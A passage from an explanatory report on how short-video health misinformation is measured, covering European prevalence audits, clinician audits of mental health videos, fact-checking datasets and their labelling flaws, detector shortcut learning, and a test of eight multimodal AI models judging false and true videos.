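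Many of the disagreements were between "credible" and "unverifiable". In 99 cases the second fact-checker chose "credible" where the first had chosen "unverifiable", and in 39 cases the reverse happened. These disagreements don't change the 25.0%, because both labels count as legitimate in the formula. But they affect the 44% and 64% figures, which leave out unverifiable posts and would be lower if more posts counted as credible.

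The choice of keywords is a bigger source of uncertainty. To test this, *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation* repeatedly drew a new keyword list at random from the original, with some terms repeated and others left out, and recalculated prevalence each time. TikTok's interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. For Polish TikTok posts, where the estimate was 7.6%, the interval ran from zero to 19.2%. Correcting for labelling errors moved TikTok's overall estimate by less than one percentage point but raised the figure for French Facebook posts from 16.0% to 21.3%.

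The second audit's interval of 22.6% to 27.5% accounts for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of keywords. If its TikTok results are as sensitive to keywords as the first round's were, the interval should be nearly three times as wide. Even that would be too narrow, because reshuffling the keyword list can't show what the team would have found with keywords not on it.

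Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) put TikTok's prevalence at 20.2% in the first round, in March and April 2025, almost five points below the figure for the second round. The share of problematic posts rose from 34.1% to 43.2% over the same period. Some of the rise may come from a change in how the team collected TikTok videos. The first round drew on 15,270 posts, found with the search tool and a commercial data service. The second drew on 106,722, many of them from TikTok's research interface, which the team had gained access to too late for the first round. The ranking is more convincing, since TikTok came highest and LinkedIn lowest both times.

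Results also varied widely around the four-country average. In the second round, TikTok's prevalence was about 39% in France and about 17% in Spain. French users may see more false posts, but each country had its own fact-checkers and its own keywords on national politics, so the audit can't fully separate differences in content from differences in method.

### AI-generated posts

For every false post, the fact-checkers also recorded whether it contained AI-generated images or video and whether anyone had labelled it as such. They found AI-generated material in 24% of the false posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. They judged by eye and didn't try to identify AI-written text, so the true shares could be higher. About 6% of the TikTok posts in the prevalence calculation were therefore false and contained visibly AI-generated material. Most false posts showed no sign of AI, so a system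 that looked only for synthetic footage would miss them.

One of the false posts was a YouTube video in which "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated character, says that honey can raise testosterone levels. She wears a white coat and has fake diplomas on the wall. Plausible proof of this kind is now easy to make. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label.

Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated false posts had a visible label. Science Feedback gives the rates on each platform as 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero elsewhere, but an overall rate can't be higher than every rate that goes into it. The three figures add up to roughly 16.5%, so they are probably shares of all the AI-generated false posts. They would fit a total of 109 such posts, 18 of them labelled: 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. TikTok's own labelling rate would then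 be higher than 14%, although the numbers are too small to compare platforms precisely.

Viewers would have learned from a label that Dr. Navarro doesn't exist, but not whether honey raises testosterone, which a real doctor could also get wrong.

### Audits of mental health videos

In narrower audits, clinicians or trained coders judge videos on one medical topic. These audits often report striking figures, but "inaccurate" can mean that a video departs from diagnostic criteria, leaves something out, or says something false.

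In *A double-edged hashtag*, Karasavva, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined the 100 most-viewed TikTok videos under #ADHD on one day in January 2023, excluding two that gave no information about the condition. Two clinical psychologists, each with more than 20 years' experience of ADHD, checked every claim about symptoms against the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. Fewer than half of the claims matched a symptom in the manual.

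This doesn't mean that more than half of the claims were false. When a claim didn't match, the psychologists also recorded whether it described something strongly linked to ADHD (their example was poor working memory), a sign of another disorder, a problem common to several disorders, or normal human experience. A claim about poor working memory would fail the DSM-5 test but still be useful to viewers. Many claims also took the form "My ADHD makes me do this". The speaker may have the habit but be wrong about its cause, or may be right about her own case but mislead viewers who assume that the habit is a symptom.

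The psychologists agreed on 84.8% of their judgements about whether a claim matched the manual, with a kappa of 0.686. They agreed 96.4% of the time on whether a claim showed impulsivity, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.687. Impulsivity rarely came up, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed on most claims anyway. The psychologists couldn't agree reliably on whether a video showed symptoms of realistic severity. This is a serious gap, because an exaggerated portrayal can mislead viewers even if every symptom in it is genuine.

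The creator gave no source in 93.9% of the videos. This makes the claims harder to check, because fact-checkers most often refute a false claim by examining the source behind it, as Glockner and colleagues found.

The depression audit measured something closer to completeness. Rainer, van der Wal and Beyens (2026), in *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok*, analysed 210 English-language videos, most of which they found with searches such as "depression symptoms". They scored each video from 0 to 4, using criteria based on the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases:

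- whether the video showed a core symptom, meaning low mood or loss of interest, together with at least one other recognised symptom
- whether it conveyed how often the symptoms occur
- whether it conveyed how long they last, which for a depressive episode is at least two weeks
- whether it included experiences that are not diagnostic symptoms

The average score was 1.21. A video saying that depression can make people tired and hopeless would lose marks for omitting core symptoms, frequency and duration, although nothing in it is false. The omission can still harm someone who has felt low for three days and takes the video as a diagnosis. Adding context would fix this, but labelling the video "false" would be a mistake.

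Medical professionals scored only slightly higher than other creators, and the difference was not statistically significant. A doctor's presence is therefore weak evidence that a short video gives complete information. Scores also didn't predict engagement (likes, comments, saves and shares), but personal stories, emotional appeals and background music were all associated with more of it. A platform that selected videos to check by popularity alone would therefore not be targeting the least complete ones.

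*Insufficient Quality of Mental Health Information on German-Speaking TikTok* (2026) comes closer to measuring falsity. It rated 177 videos on six conditions and found that 19.2% were correct, 33.3% incorrect and 18.1% overgeneralised, while 29.4% were personal experience. The personal experience category works much like "unverifiable" in the European audit. Excluding those 52 videos raises the incorrect share from a third to 47%. It would also be accurate to report that only one video in five was correct, but readers might then assume that the other four were false.

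Some audits don't measure truth directly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality evaluation of short videos about insomnia on TikTok and Bilibili*, had two physicians rate 130 videos on standard scales for the quality and reliability of health information. *Quality and Perception of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Content on TikTok* (2025) found a high prevalence of misleading and overgeneralising videos, but also criticised the lack of practical guidance, which makes a video less helpful but not less true.

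Karasavva and colleagues cite a systematic review which concluded that researchers find misinformation to be common across many health topics, including vaccination and eating disorders. They also cite two audits of autism videos, one of which rated 41% "inaccurate" and the other 41% "misleading". The two audits used different categories and different raters, so the matching figures are not a replication. The review and the audits are good evidence that poor health information is widespread on social media, but averaging their percentages would not produce a meaningful estimate of how much health content is false.

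### From a sample to a platform, and from a label to a refutation

None of these audits measures the share of false videos among everything people upload. The European audit excluded entertainment, sport and recipes without health claims, which a platform's detector would still have to process. On Facebook and Instagram, it could search only some public accounts, mostly those with large followings. The health audits each cover a single topic and often sample only the most popular results. *Quality and Reliability of Transarterial Chemoembolization Videos on TikTok and Bilibili* (2025), an audit of videos about a cancer treatment, acknowledges that a top-100 sample may miss accurate videos that few people see.

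So the 25.0% figure can't simply replace p, the share of false videos, in the precision formula. It might be a fair starting point for a platform that first filtered its videos by similar topics and then checked the most-viewed ones. The right value could be far lower for a detector that scans all uploads, and a platform would have to label a random sample of its own videos to find out.

An expert's label also differs from a documented refutation. The European fact-checkers had to choose a category for each post, but the published procedure doesn't ask them to record the evidence for their choice. Their experience makes the labels credible in aggregate, and a few mistakes in either direction would barely change a percentage. A mistake would matter much more to a creator whose video a platform had removed, who could reasonably ask which study or official record contradicted it.

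Science Feedback explains its reasoning in only a few cases, including the honey video. It says that some studies have explored the effect in rats, but that no solid evidence supports the claim in humans. That is a good reason to call the video misleading, especially since its doctor is invented, but it doesn't show that honey has no effect on testosterone in humans. Under the three verdicts that Chen and colleagues use, "honey raises testosterone in men" would probably be "insufficient", while "research has shown that honey raises testosterone in men" would be "refuted". The label "mis/disinformation" covers both, so anyone testing an automated fact-checker on this video would first have to decide which claim the video makes.

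## How research datasets label videos, and where labels go wrong

Researchers need videos with known correct labels to test an automated fact-checker. They take these from datasets that they also use to train detectors. Most datasets use two labels, "fake" and "real", and a video's label depends on how the researchers found it as well as on what it claims.

### Starting from a published debunk

*FakeSV* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build a dataset of labelled videos. Researchers can collect videos on a broad topic, such as COVID-19, and ask skilled annotators to judge each one, or they can start from claims that fact-checkers have already debunked and look for videos about them. The second way is much easier for annotators, who only have to compare each video with a finished fact-check. Qi and colleagues chose it, and later short-video datasets followed their procedure.

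They gathered 99,970 debunking articles that Chinese fact-checking sites had published between January 2011 and January 2022, and kept those containing the word "video". Software extracted the sentence that stated each rumour and removed duplicates. The researchers turned the results into 854 search terms, such as "Cabbage is made of wax", and searched Douyin and Kuaishou. Nine postgraduates then sorted 11,603 videos into four groups:

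- fake, if the video contained misinformation that a published article had debunked
- real, if the annotator found an official news report about the same news
- debunked, if the video itself corrected the rumour
- other, if the video was useless or unverifiable.

After disputed cases were removed and the groups balanced, the dataset had 1,827 fake, 1,827 real and 1,884 debunking videos about 738 events. Detectors usually train on the fake and real ones. *Mining the Social Fabric* (2025), for example, uses a slightly smaller version with 3,624 videos.

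Qi and colleagues report that the whole annotation effort took about 85 hours. If that is the combined time of all nine annotators, they spent an average of 26 seconds on each video. If each annotator worked 85 hours, the average was about four minutes. Both are quick because fact-checkers had already done the slow work of checking the claims.

Bu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *FakingRecipe*, repeated the procedure in English to build a dataset called FakeTT. They took 365 false news events from reports by the fact-checking site Snopes, searched TikTok for them and collected 8,982 videos. At least two annotators independently labelled each video fake, real or uncertain, and the lead researcher settled conflicts by rereading the fact-check. This produced 1,336 fake and 867 real videos, about a quarter of those collected. Removing videos of three minutes or more left 1,172 fake and 819 real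 videos, covering 286 events.

*Multimodal Learning for Fake News Detection in Short Videos* (Li, Chiam and colleagues, 2025) presents VESV, a dataset of 603 TikTok videos on topics such as COVID-19, climate change and cancer. Annotators could label a video real, fake or, if it told an entirely personal story or made claims that nobody could cross-check, "ambiguous". But the published totals, 324 real and 279 fake, account for all 603 videos, and the results table combines "Fake (+Ambiguous)" in one class. A patient's account of her own cancer treatment could therefore count as fake. FakeSV would have excluded the same video, and the European audit would have classed it as unverifiable and counted it as legitimate.

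### Labels that record what is wrong

The label "fake" doesn't tell a viewer or a researcher what is wrong with a video, so several newer datasets add an error type.

Wang, Qian and Li (2025), in *FMNV*, knew the error type of each fake because they made the fakes themselves. They collected 2,393 videos that 27 news organisations had posted on YouTube and Twitter, and altered 1,500 of them:

| Error type | Videos | What the researchers did |
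|---|---|---|
| Contextual dishonesty | 600 | Had a language model change the title's meaning, for example by moving a survey of students from London to New York |
| Cherry-picked editing | 450 | Removed shots at even intervals and joined the rest |
| Synthetic voiceover | 300 | Replaced the narration with an AI voice reading an unrelated script |
| Contrived absurdity | 150 | Had a language model exaggerate the title until it defied common sense |

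The researchers know exactly what they changed, but a changed video isn't necessarily false. A report on a road accident may still be accurate without a few of its shots. This software also removed shots regardless of what they showed, unlike a person cherry-picking footage.

*Multimodal Fake News Video Explanation* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,500 fake videos from FMNV with 1,172 from FakeTT to make FakeVE, a dataset in which every video has a written explanation of what is wrong. FakeVE uses nearly the same four error types, with "splice tampering" in place of cherry-picked editing. Annotators wrote the explanations from the frames, title and transcript, and were told to describe a contradiction, using words such as "but" or "while".

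That works for a title that contradicts its footage, but not for the pan video, in which the speech, text and footage could all agree that the coating is poisonous. The claim doesn't defy common sense either, so none of the four error types fits. Finding the mistake requires comparing the video with external evidence, such as the regulators' assessments. Snopes had published evidence about the FakeTT events, but the instructions didn't ask annotators to cite it.

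Two datasets from 2026, built by overlapping teams, use a longer list of ten error types, given below. *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildFakeBench, which has 10,107 videos, 4,122 of them labelled as misinformation. *From Detection to Understanding* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MisVideoQA, which has 5,235 multiple-choice questions about 1,174 videos and adds "real" and "debunking" to the list.

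| Error type | What annotators look for | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | AI made or heavily edited the video | Technique |
| Text tampering | A misleading change to the title, caption or on-screen text | Technique |
| Video tampering | Altered or spliced footage | Technique |
| Audio tampering | A manipulated voice or background sound | Technique |
| Event splicing | Unrelated real clips joined into a false story | Technique |
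| Faulty logic | A false analogy or a false cause | Reasoning |
| Exaggerated narration | Overstated or sensational language | Rhetoric |
| Offensive content | Implicit hate speech or a personal attack | Rhetoric |
| Knowledge error | A misreading of legitimate information | Cause of the mistake |
| Event fabrication | An event that never happened | What is false |

Each video gets one label, although several may apply. The pan video contains a knowledge error because it applies a concern about PFOA to PTFE. It also contains faulty logic if the presenter treats loose flakes as proof of poisoning, and exaggerated narration if he says that families are eating poison every day. The label "AI-generated content" would be correct for the video of Dr. Navarro, the AI-generated doctor in the European audit, but would leave out the mistake about honey. "Offensive content" may not involve a false claim,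 which is why the European audit kept abusive posts separate. Huang and colleagues avoid some of this overlap by using only three error types.

Overlapping categories can make a reasonable answer count as wrong. One MisVideoQA video has a title about US presidents wishing Jimmy Carter a happy 100th birthday, but the voice in it talks about the 2024 election. The correct answer is listed as "audio tampering". One tested model chose "AI-generated content", which would also be right if the voice is synthetic. Across the dataset, the best score for naming the error type was about 60%, compared with 94% for describing what a video shows. Some of that gap probably reflects the overlapping categories rather than the models' ability.

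MisVideoQA also asks whether the publisher's intent was public interest, economic interest, political interest or psychological fulfilment. A false health tip could come from someone selling a remedy or from a worried parent, and the video may look the same either way. An AI model wrote the questions and answers. Experts reviewed them, but Zeng, Wu and colleagues describe a review that concentrates on the questions leading up to the error type, which don't cover intent.

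Zeng, Yang and colleagues describe WildFakeBench as a collection of real-world videos, but they report in their ethics statement that it includes 2,393 videos from FMNV, the same number as in the whole FMNV dataset. FMNV contains 1,500 videos that researchers altered to make fakes. If these kept their "fake" label in WildFakeBench, they make up 36% of its 4,122 misinformation videos.

The published scores also support this. Nearly all the accuracy figures for text, video and audio tampering correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 600, 450 and 300, the sizes of three of FMNV's groups. MisVideoQA includes 292 FMNV videos, exactly as many as its text, video and audio tampering cases combined. A high score on these categories would therefore mainly show that a system can recognise FMNV's automated edits, which may differ from the edits people make on Douyin or TikTok.

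*Perception, Understanding and Reasoning* (Yakun, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides 36,240 human-annotated questions and answers that label the steps of detection as well as the verdict. The step labels can show whether a system misread the footage or reasoned badly about it.

### Where labels go wrong

**Annotators can mislabel a video by judging its event instead of its own claim.** One fake video in FakeSV shows police beside West Lake in Hangzhou, with a title announcing an emergency, but the footage shows a drill. The same search could also find a post with the same footage and the accurate title "police drill". An annotator who recognised the footage and paid little attention to the title might label both fake. Qi and colleagues assigned videos to annotators by event, which makes comparison easier but could also encourage this mistake.

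*Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026) found that most events in FakeSV, FakeTT and the older FVC dataset have only fake videos or only real ones. This makes it hard to notice if annotators mistakenly labelled the event instead of the video, because the two labels would usually match. It doesn't prove that they did, since people who post about a rumour often just repeat it.

**One label can cover several claims.** FakeSV and FakeTT label a whole video fake if a single claim in it has been debunked. In one MisVideoQA video, the narrator says that Venezuela has the world's largest oil reserves, was once Latin America's wealthiest country, couldn't repay its debt to China and offered China an island instead. The label is "event fabrication", which presumably refers to the island. A system that rejected only the island claim would score the same as one that rejected all four claims, including the one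 about oil reserves. *Yesterday's News* (2024) describes the same practice in text datasets, where researchers check one claim and apply the result to the entire article.

**"Real" can mean "reported by the news".** Annotators for FakeSV and FakeTT could label a video real only if they found an official news report to support it. This rule prevents guessing, but it excludes a resident's accurate video of a flooded street if no news outlet covered the flood, because the video isn't fake either. The real videos that remain look like professional news. Qi and colleagues found that most of their publishers had verified accounts, and that their titles used more journalistic language and focused more on accidents and disasters.

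The rule can also lead annotators to label a misleading video "real". A news report may confirm that a flood happened without confirming that the footage shows it. An annotator who checked only the event could then accept old footage because its caption is true.

**Some datasets leave out uncertain cases.** FakeSV and FakeTT exclude videos without enough evidence for a verdict, and Qi and colleagues also dropped controversial ones. A working pipeline can't exclude such cases, and MiniVer-V keeps them.

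This choice also affects how researchers score AI models. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) counts "cannot determine" as a wrong answer on FakeSV and FakeTT. Bu and colleagues told GPT-4 not to give answers such as "undetermined". Under these rules, a model that guesses at random on difficult videos is right about half the time, while one that abstains gets no credit.

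**Verdicts can become outdated.** The debunks behind FakeSV span 11 years. To find more videos, Qi and colleagues rewrote the rumours in more general terms, which can remove the details that made them false. One of their search terms is "A cabbage sells for 38.60 RMB". A fact-checker may have been right that nobody paid that price in a particular market in a particular week, but a seller in another market might charge it later. An annotator who overlooked the date would then label an accurate video fake.

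The Taiwanese fact-check about Maine could become outdated in a similar way once the state's 2030 ban takes effect. Qi and colleagues don't describe rechecking old debunks, so readers can't tell from their account how many labels this affects.

### What agreement figures measure

Annotators usually agree. Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for FakeSV, 0.827 for FakeTT and 0.865 for FakeVE. The FakeSV and FakeVE figures come from pilot tests, so they don't measure agreement on the finished datasets. Li, Chiam and colleagues report no figure for VESV. For WildFakeBench and MisVideoQA, at least three experts labelled each video, and the researchers required a unanimous decision. They excluded only about 1.3% of videos as too unclear. Neither team reports how often the experts agreed at first, which would be more useful to know because the ten error types overlap.

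High agreement shows that annotators applied the same rules in the same way, but their labels can still be wrong. Two people who compare a video with the same outdated fact-check will probably agree on the wrong label.

The time spent on FakeTT also suggests that annotators did little independent checking. Eleven people worked for about six hours each, a total of 66 hours. If they judged each of the 8,982 videos twice, they had about 13 seconds per judgement, while the average video in the final dataset lasts 48 seconds. They could probably dismiss many irrelevant videos at a glance, but even if they spent all their time on the 2,203 videos they labelled fake or real, they had less than a minute per judgement. That may be long enough to recognise a known rumour, but not to investigate a video's other claims.

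Label errors can distort test scores considerably. Suppose a detector is right about a share a of the videos, and a share e of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the detector's measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers videos on which the detector and the label are both right. The second covers videos on which both are wrong, which count as correct because the two agree. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that 6% to 21% of labels were wrong in the datasets it examined, which were not video datasets. At those rates, a detector that is right 90% of the time would score between 73% and 85%. If the detector had learned the annotators' mistakes during training, its score could be too high instead. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues reports an error rate for the final labels, so it isn't clear how far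 off the scores on FakeSV and FakeTT are, or in which direction.

### What detectors learn from the labels

A detector can score well without judging whether a claim is true, by relying on surface patterns that happen to correlate with the labels in a dataset. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines it in a widely used collection of news articles. Published detectors report accuracies above 99% on such collections, even though checking a claim generally requires evidence from outside the text. Detectors score lower on the video datasets, but the same problem appears there.

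The publisher's account is one shortcut a detector can use. Qi and colleagues' own detector, SV-FEND, classified 79.3% of FakeSV videos correctly when it used all the available information. A version that used only the viewers' comments and the publisher's description, without the title, on-screen text, footage or sound, still classified 74.9% correctly. Most of the detector's accuracy above 50% therefore did not require the video itself.

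Some of that information helps detect fake videos. Viewers posted comments such as "Fake!" under 18% of the fake videos and only 4% of the real ones. But detectors that used comments alone scored only about 63% to 64%, so much of the useful information probably came from the publisher's description. That description can't show whether a particular claim is true, and the link between verified accounts and real videos may partly result from the rule that a video needs a news report to be labeled real.

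Production style is another shortcut. Bu and colleagues found that fake videos tended to have more emotional music, plainer text colours and simpler editing. Their detector, FakingRecipe, uses such differences and correctly classified 85.4% of videos on FakeSV and 79.2% on FakeTT. In one example, the part of the detector that analyses editing classified a fake video as real because it looked polished, while the other part classified it as fake because of emotional wording in the title. The detector could also make the opposite error and label an honest cooking video as fake because its captions are plain.

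The results on FMNV show that some scores depend little on meaning. Three detectors reached 84% to 88% accuracy on videos with missing shots, but only 60% to 65% on videos with rewritten titles. Missing shots matter less than a title made false by changing "London" to "New York", because the story may still be true without them. The detectors did better on missing shots, probably because cutting a video leaves traces they can pick up.

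Detectors can also learn to recognise events. If every training video about wax cabbages is fake, a detector can label the next one correctly without checking the claim. Researchers try to prevent this with an event split, which puts all the videos about one event in either the training set or the test set. The alternative is a temporal split, which trains on older videos and tests on newer ones. This resembles real use more closely, but old rumours often return, so the same event can appear in both sets. Qi and colleagues found that new fake videos appeared after the debunk in 39% of the 434 events with debunking videos.

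Of the five detectors that Qi and colleagues tested on both splits, four did worse on the event split, by about two to four percentage points. *T³SVFND* (2025) likewise found that existing detectors did significantly worse on unseen events. The drop in Qi and colleagues' tests is modest, and some of it may have other causes, since the two splits test different videos. But an event split removes only one shortcut. The unseen events still come from the same platforms, with the same kinds of publisher and labelling rules, so account and style cues still help detectors predict the labels.

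The base-rate problem applies to these detectors too. On FakeSV, FakingRecipe caught 92% of the fake videos and wrongly flagged 24% of the real ones. Its precision was 83% on this test set, where more than half of the videos were fake. By the earlier formula, precision would fall to about 57% if 25% of videos were false, and to less than 4% if 1% were. These figures hold only if the videos that aren't false resemble the real ones in FakeSV, which mostly come from verified accounts. The detector might wrongly flag honest videos by ordinary users, such as kitchen demonstrations, much more often.

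## Tests of AI models on videos with plausible proof

The detectors for the datasets above learned from labelled videos, so they could pick up patterns specific to one dataset. General-purpose multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, don't need that training. A user can show one a video and ask whether it contains misinformation. Huang and colleagues tested eight models this way on their 200 Chinese videos, one of which makes the pan claim. The models had no search tool or documents, so the test measures how well they judge plausible proof using only the video and what they learned in training.

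### The videos and their errors

Of the 200 videos, half are false and half are true. For the false ones, the researchers began with 100 claims that professional fact-checking channels had debunked on Douyin and on Bilibili, another Chinese video site. They then found the original posts on Douyin and Kuaishou. For the true ones, they looked for promotional or educational videos making claims that Piyao, China's central rumour-refuting platform, had verified. The videos cover health and lifestyle (78), processed food and additives (44), fresh produce and livestock (41), and household materials and appliances (37).

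The researchers annotated each false video with its core claim, why that claim is wrong, the evidence fact-checkers used, and one of three error types. One video's core claim is that people can't reuse PET bottles, the usual kind for water and soft drinks, because the bottles release plasticisers (additives that make stiff plastics flexible) when heated. The paper doesn't give this video's error type, which would depend on how the presenter argued, so the last column below uses invented versions of the video.

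| Error type | False videos | Definition | How a PET video could commit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental error | 16 | The experiment lacks rigour, uses a flawed method or is irrelevant to the claim | The presenter pours in boiling water, the bottle shrivels, and he says that plasticisers are leaking out. The shrivelling shows only that heat softens PET. |
| Logical fallacy | 55 | The conclusion doesn't follow from the argument | The presenter says that some plastics contain harmful plasticisers and PET is a plastic, so PET bottles must be harmful. |
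| Fabricated claim | 29 | The speaker invented the assertion or the data behind it, or has no grounds for it | The presenter reports that a laboratory found plasticisers in nine out of ten reused bottles, but no laboratory ran such a test. |

The first two types overlap, because an experiment that is irrelevant to its claim is also a bad argument. The researchers set out to study rumours with apparent proof, but they attributed only 16 of the false videos to a faulty experiment. Scores for the whole set therefore mostly reflect how models handle weak arguments and invented facts.

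### The belief score

Each model rated each video from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 means "very confident that the content has no misinformation", 7 means very confident that it has some, and 4 means no confidence either way. Huang and colleagues converted each rating r into a belief score:

score for a false video = max((r − 4) / 3, 0)

score for a true video = max((4 − r) / 3, 0)

Suppose three models rate the PET video, which is false, at 2, 4 and 6. The rating of 2 indicates trust in the video, and (2 − 4) / 3 is negative, so it scores zero. The rating of 4 is neutral and also scores zero. The rating of 6 scores (6 − 4) / 3, or 0.67. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the videos and multiplied by 100.

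The formula gives an undecided model no more credit than one that is confidently wrong, which penalises abstention in the same way as the scoring rules on FakeSV and FakeTT. A model that rated every video 7 would score 100 on the false videos and zero on the true ones, for an overall score of 50. A model that leaned the right way on all 200 videos, but was only slightly confident each time, could score just 33.

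The belief score therefore doesn't measure the share of videos a model judged correctly. It also can't be used to calculate the catch rate and false-alarm rate in the precision formula, so these results can't be used to estimate how a model would perform on a platform where 1% of videos are false.

### Results from the claim and from the video

The researchers tested each model separately on five inputs: the core claim as written down by a person, the on-screen text, the speech transcript, a set of frames, and the frames and transcript together. The table gives overall belief scores.

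| Model | Claim | On-screen text | Transcript | Frames | Frames and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 74.0 | 56.3 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Seed 1.6 Thinking | 74.5 | 60.8 | 53.0 | 71.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8 | 56.7 | 45.2 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 57.3 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 53.8 | 53.0 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 50.8 |
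| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 55.2 | 34.0 | 23.0 | 40.7 | 35.2 |
| Average | 65.3 | 55.0 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 55.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when the models were given frames and transcripts. Its scores were fairly balanced, at 66.3 on true videos and about 77 on false ones. (The paper prints 77.7 for false videos, but only 76.7 fits its averages.) Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 scored below 50, which is what a model would get by rating every video 7, and Alibaba's two Qwen models scored barely above 50.

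These low scores have different causes. The Qwen models accepted videos too readily. Qwen-VL-Max scored 80.0 on true videos and 21.7 on false ones, and Qwen2.5-VL, when it saw only the frames, scored zero on false videos because it never rated one above 4. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rarely endorsed a video, scoring 54.0 on false videos but 16.3 on true ones. Since even a slightly confident correct rating earns a third of a point, o3 leaned towards "true" on at most 49 of the 100 true videos. Huang and colleagues read its explanations and concluded that it avoided affirming that a video was correct. That caution is partly reasonable for a model with no evidence to consult, although the belief score gives no credit for it.

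Small differences between the models' scores mean little. In five more runs on frames and transcripts, GPT-4o's overall score ranged from 60.0 to 62.5, compared with 59.3 in the main results.

On average, the models scored 9.5 points lower with the video than with the bare claim. Nearly all of that drop came from the false videos, where the average fell from 66.2 to 48.9 and every model did worse. On true videos, it fell only from 64.5 to 62.7. The models were thus more likely to accept a false claim, or at least less likely to reject it, when it appeared in the video.

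One explanation is that claim extraction is hard. A model watching the PET video has to identify the sentence about plasticisers as the important one, when the presenter may also talk about recycling and summer heat. Another explanation is that plausible proof makes models more likely to accept a claim, as it might with people. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because no version gave a model both the video and the written claim. If a model still accepted the PET claim when also given it in writing, extraction couldn't be the problem.

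The written claims also had an advantage that an automated pipeline wouldn't have. The researchers had found the false videos through published debunks, so they already knew which point was wrong when they wrote each claim down. The model was also told to break each written claim into assertions and check them against its knowledge base and scientific consensus, whereas for videos it was told to look for anything "factually incorrect, misleading, or unsubstantiated". Some of the 9.5-point difference may come from the more specific instructions for written claims.

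Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It scored 79.7 from the frames alone, slightly more than from the written claim, and its score fell by eight points when it also received the transcript. It could apparently extract the claim well enough from the pictures and on-screen text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Thinking also did better without the transcript, while GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with it. A platform would therefore have to test which parts of a video help the model it uses.

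The sampled frames can also miss brief events. The researchers took one frame every two seconds, up to 32 per video, and spaced the frames evenly across videos longer than 64 seconds. In the longest video, which lasts 278 seconds, the frames are almost nine seconds apart, so a quick trick in a kitchen experiment could fall between two of them. Adding the extracted on-screen text to the frames and transcript improved all five models tested this way, by 0.8 to 2.9 points.

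At platform volume, the choice of input greatly affects cost because providers usually charge by the token, the unit in which models process text and images. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 6,600 tokens per video when given frames and transcript. When given the on-screen text instead, it used about 1,060 and scored slightly higher (74.0 against 71.5). Over a million videos, that would reduce the total from 6.6 billion tokens to 1.1 billion. The saving would be smaller in practice because people had corrected the extracted text by hand before the model processed it. Qwen-VL-Max used more than 41,000 tokens per video for frames and transcript and did much worse.

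### Error types and explanations

With frames and transcript, the models' scores average about 52 on experimental errors, 46 on logical fallacies and 53 on fabricated claims. The score on fallacies may be lower because such a video can consist largely of true statements, such as that some plastics contain plasticisers. A model that confirms each statement separately may miss that the conclusion doesn't follow. But the differences are small, and one of these averages covers only 16 videos, so they don't establish that models are worse at spotting bad logic than bad experiments.

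A model can reject a false video for the wrong reason. It might dismiss the PET video because the presenter seems excitable, and get the same belief score as a model that explained the chemistry. Huang and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's explanation with the annotated reason and grade it from 1 (missed the reason) to 4 (covered it completely).

The models produced better explanations but worse belief scores when they had the video than when they had only the claim. The video helped with explanations because the annotated reason concerns the presenter's argument, and the claim "PET bottles release plasticisers when heated" leaves out that he poured boiling water into one. A fact-checker who wants to tell viewers what is wrong with a demonstration therefore has to give the model the video, even if that makes its verdict less reliable.

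Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader is a weakness because it was also one of the eight models tested, so it graded its own explanations. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) lists self-enhancement, a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly, among the biases that earlier studies discussed in AI judges. The grading instructions don't name the model that wrote each explanation, but Gemini might still rate its own way of reasoning more highly. This problem is less likely to affect its grades for the other seven models.

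### Memory in place of evidence

Huang and colleagues collected the fact-checkers' evidence for every false video but didn't show it to the models. A model that correctly rejected the PET claim might have reasoned about the chemistry or recalled a debunk from its training data. The researchers acknowledge that memorised facts could make the models' reasoning look better than it is.

The results by subject are consistent with this. Given frames and transcript, the models averaged 66.5 on health and lifestyle but 41.5 on fresh produce and livestock. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained many of the common health rumours, while other subjects included claims about recently released products.

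A model's memory can also be out of date. On household materials, the models averaged 59.9 on true videos and 33.7 on false ones, and Qwen-VL-Max scored zero on the false ones. The researchers attribute the gap to claims that used to be accurate, such as those in the pan and PET videos, which the Qwen models failed to identify as false. If they are right, a model trained on older text would confidently rate an obsolete claim as true. But the pan claim is only partly wrong, so a rating of 4 could be a sensible response to its loose wording, and the belief score would count that rating as a complete failure.

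The researchers chose such subjects over news partly because they thought that logic and common sense could expose the errors. By contrast, they say, nobody can refute a claim such as "an earthquake occurred in the middle of the Pacific yesterday" without outside information. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because a video can contain a worthless experiment and still reach a true conclusion, which a model without evidence cannot reliably detect.

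### Account names

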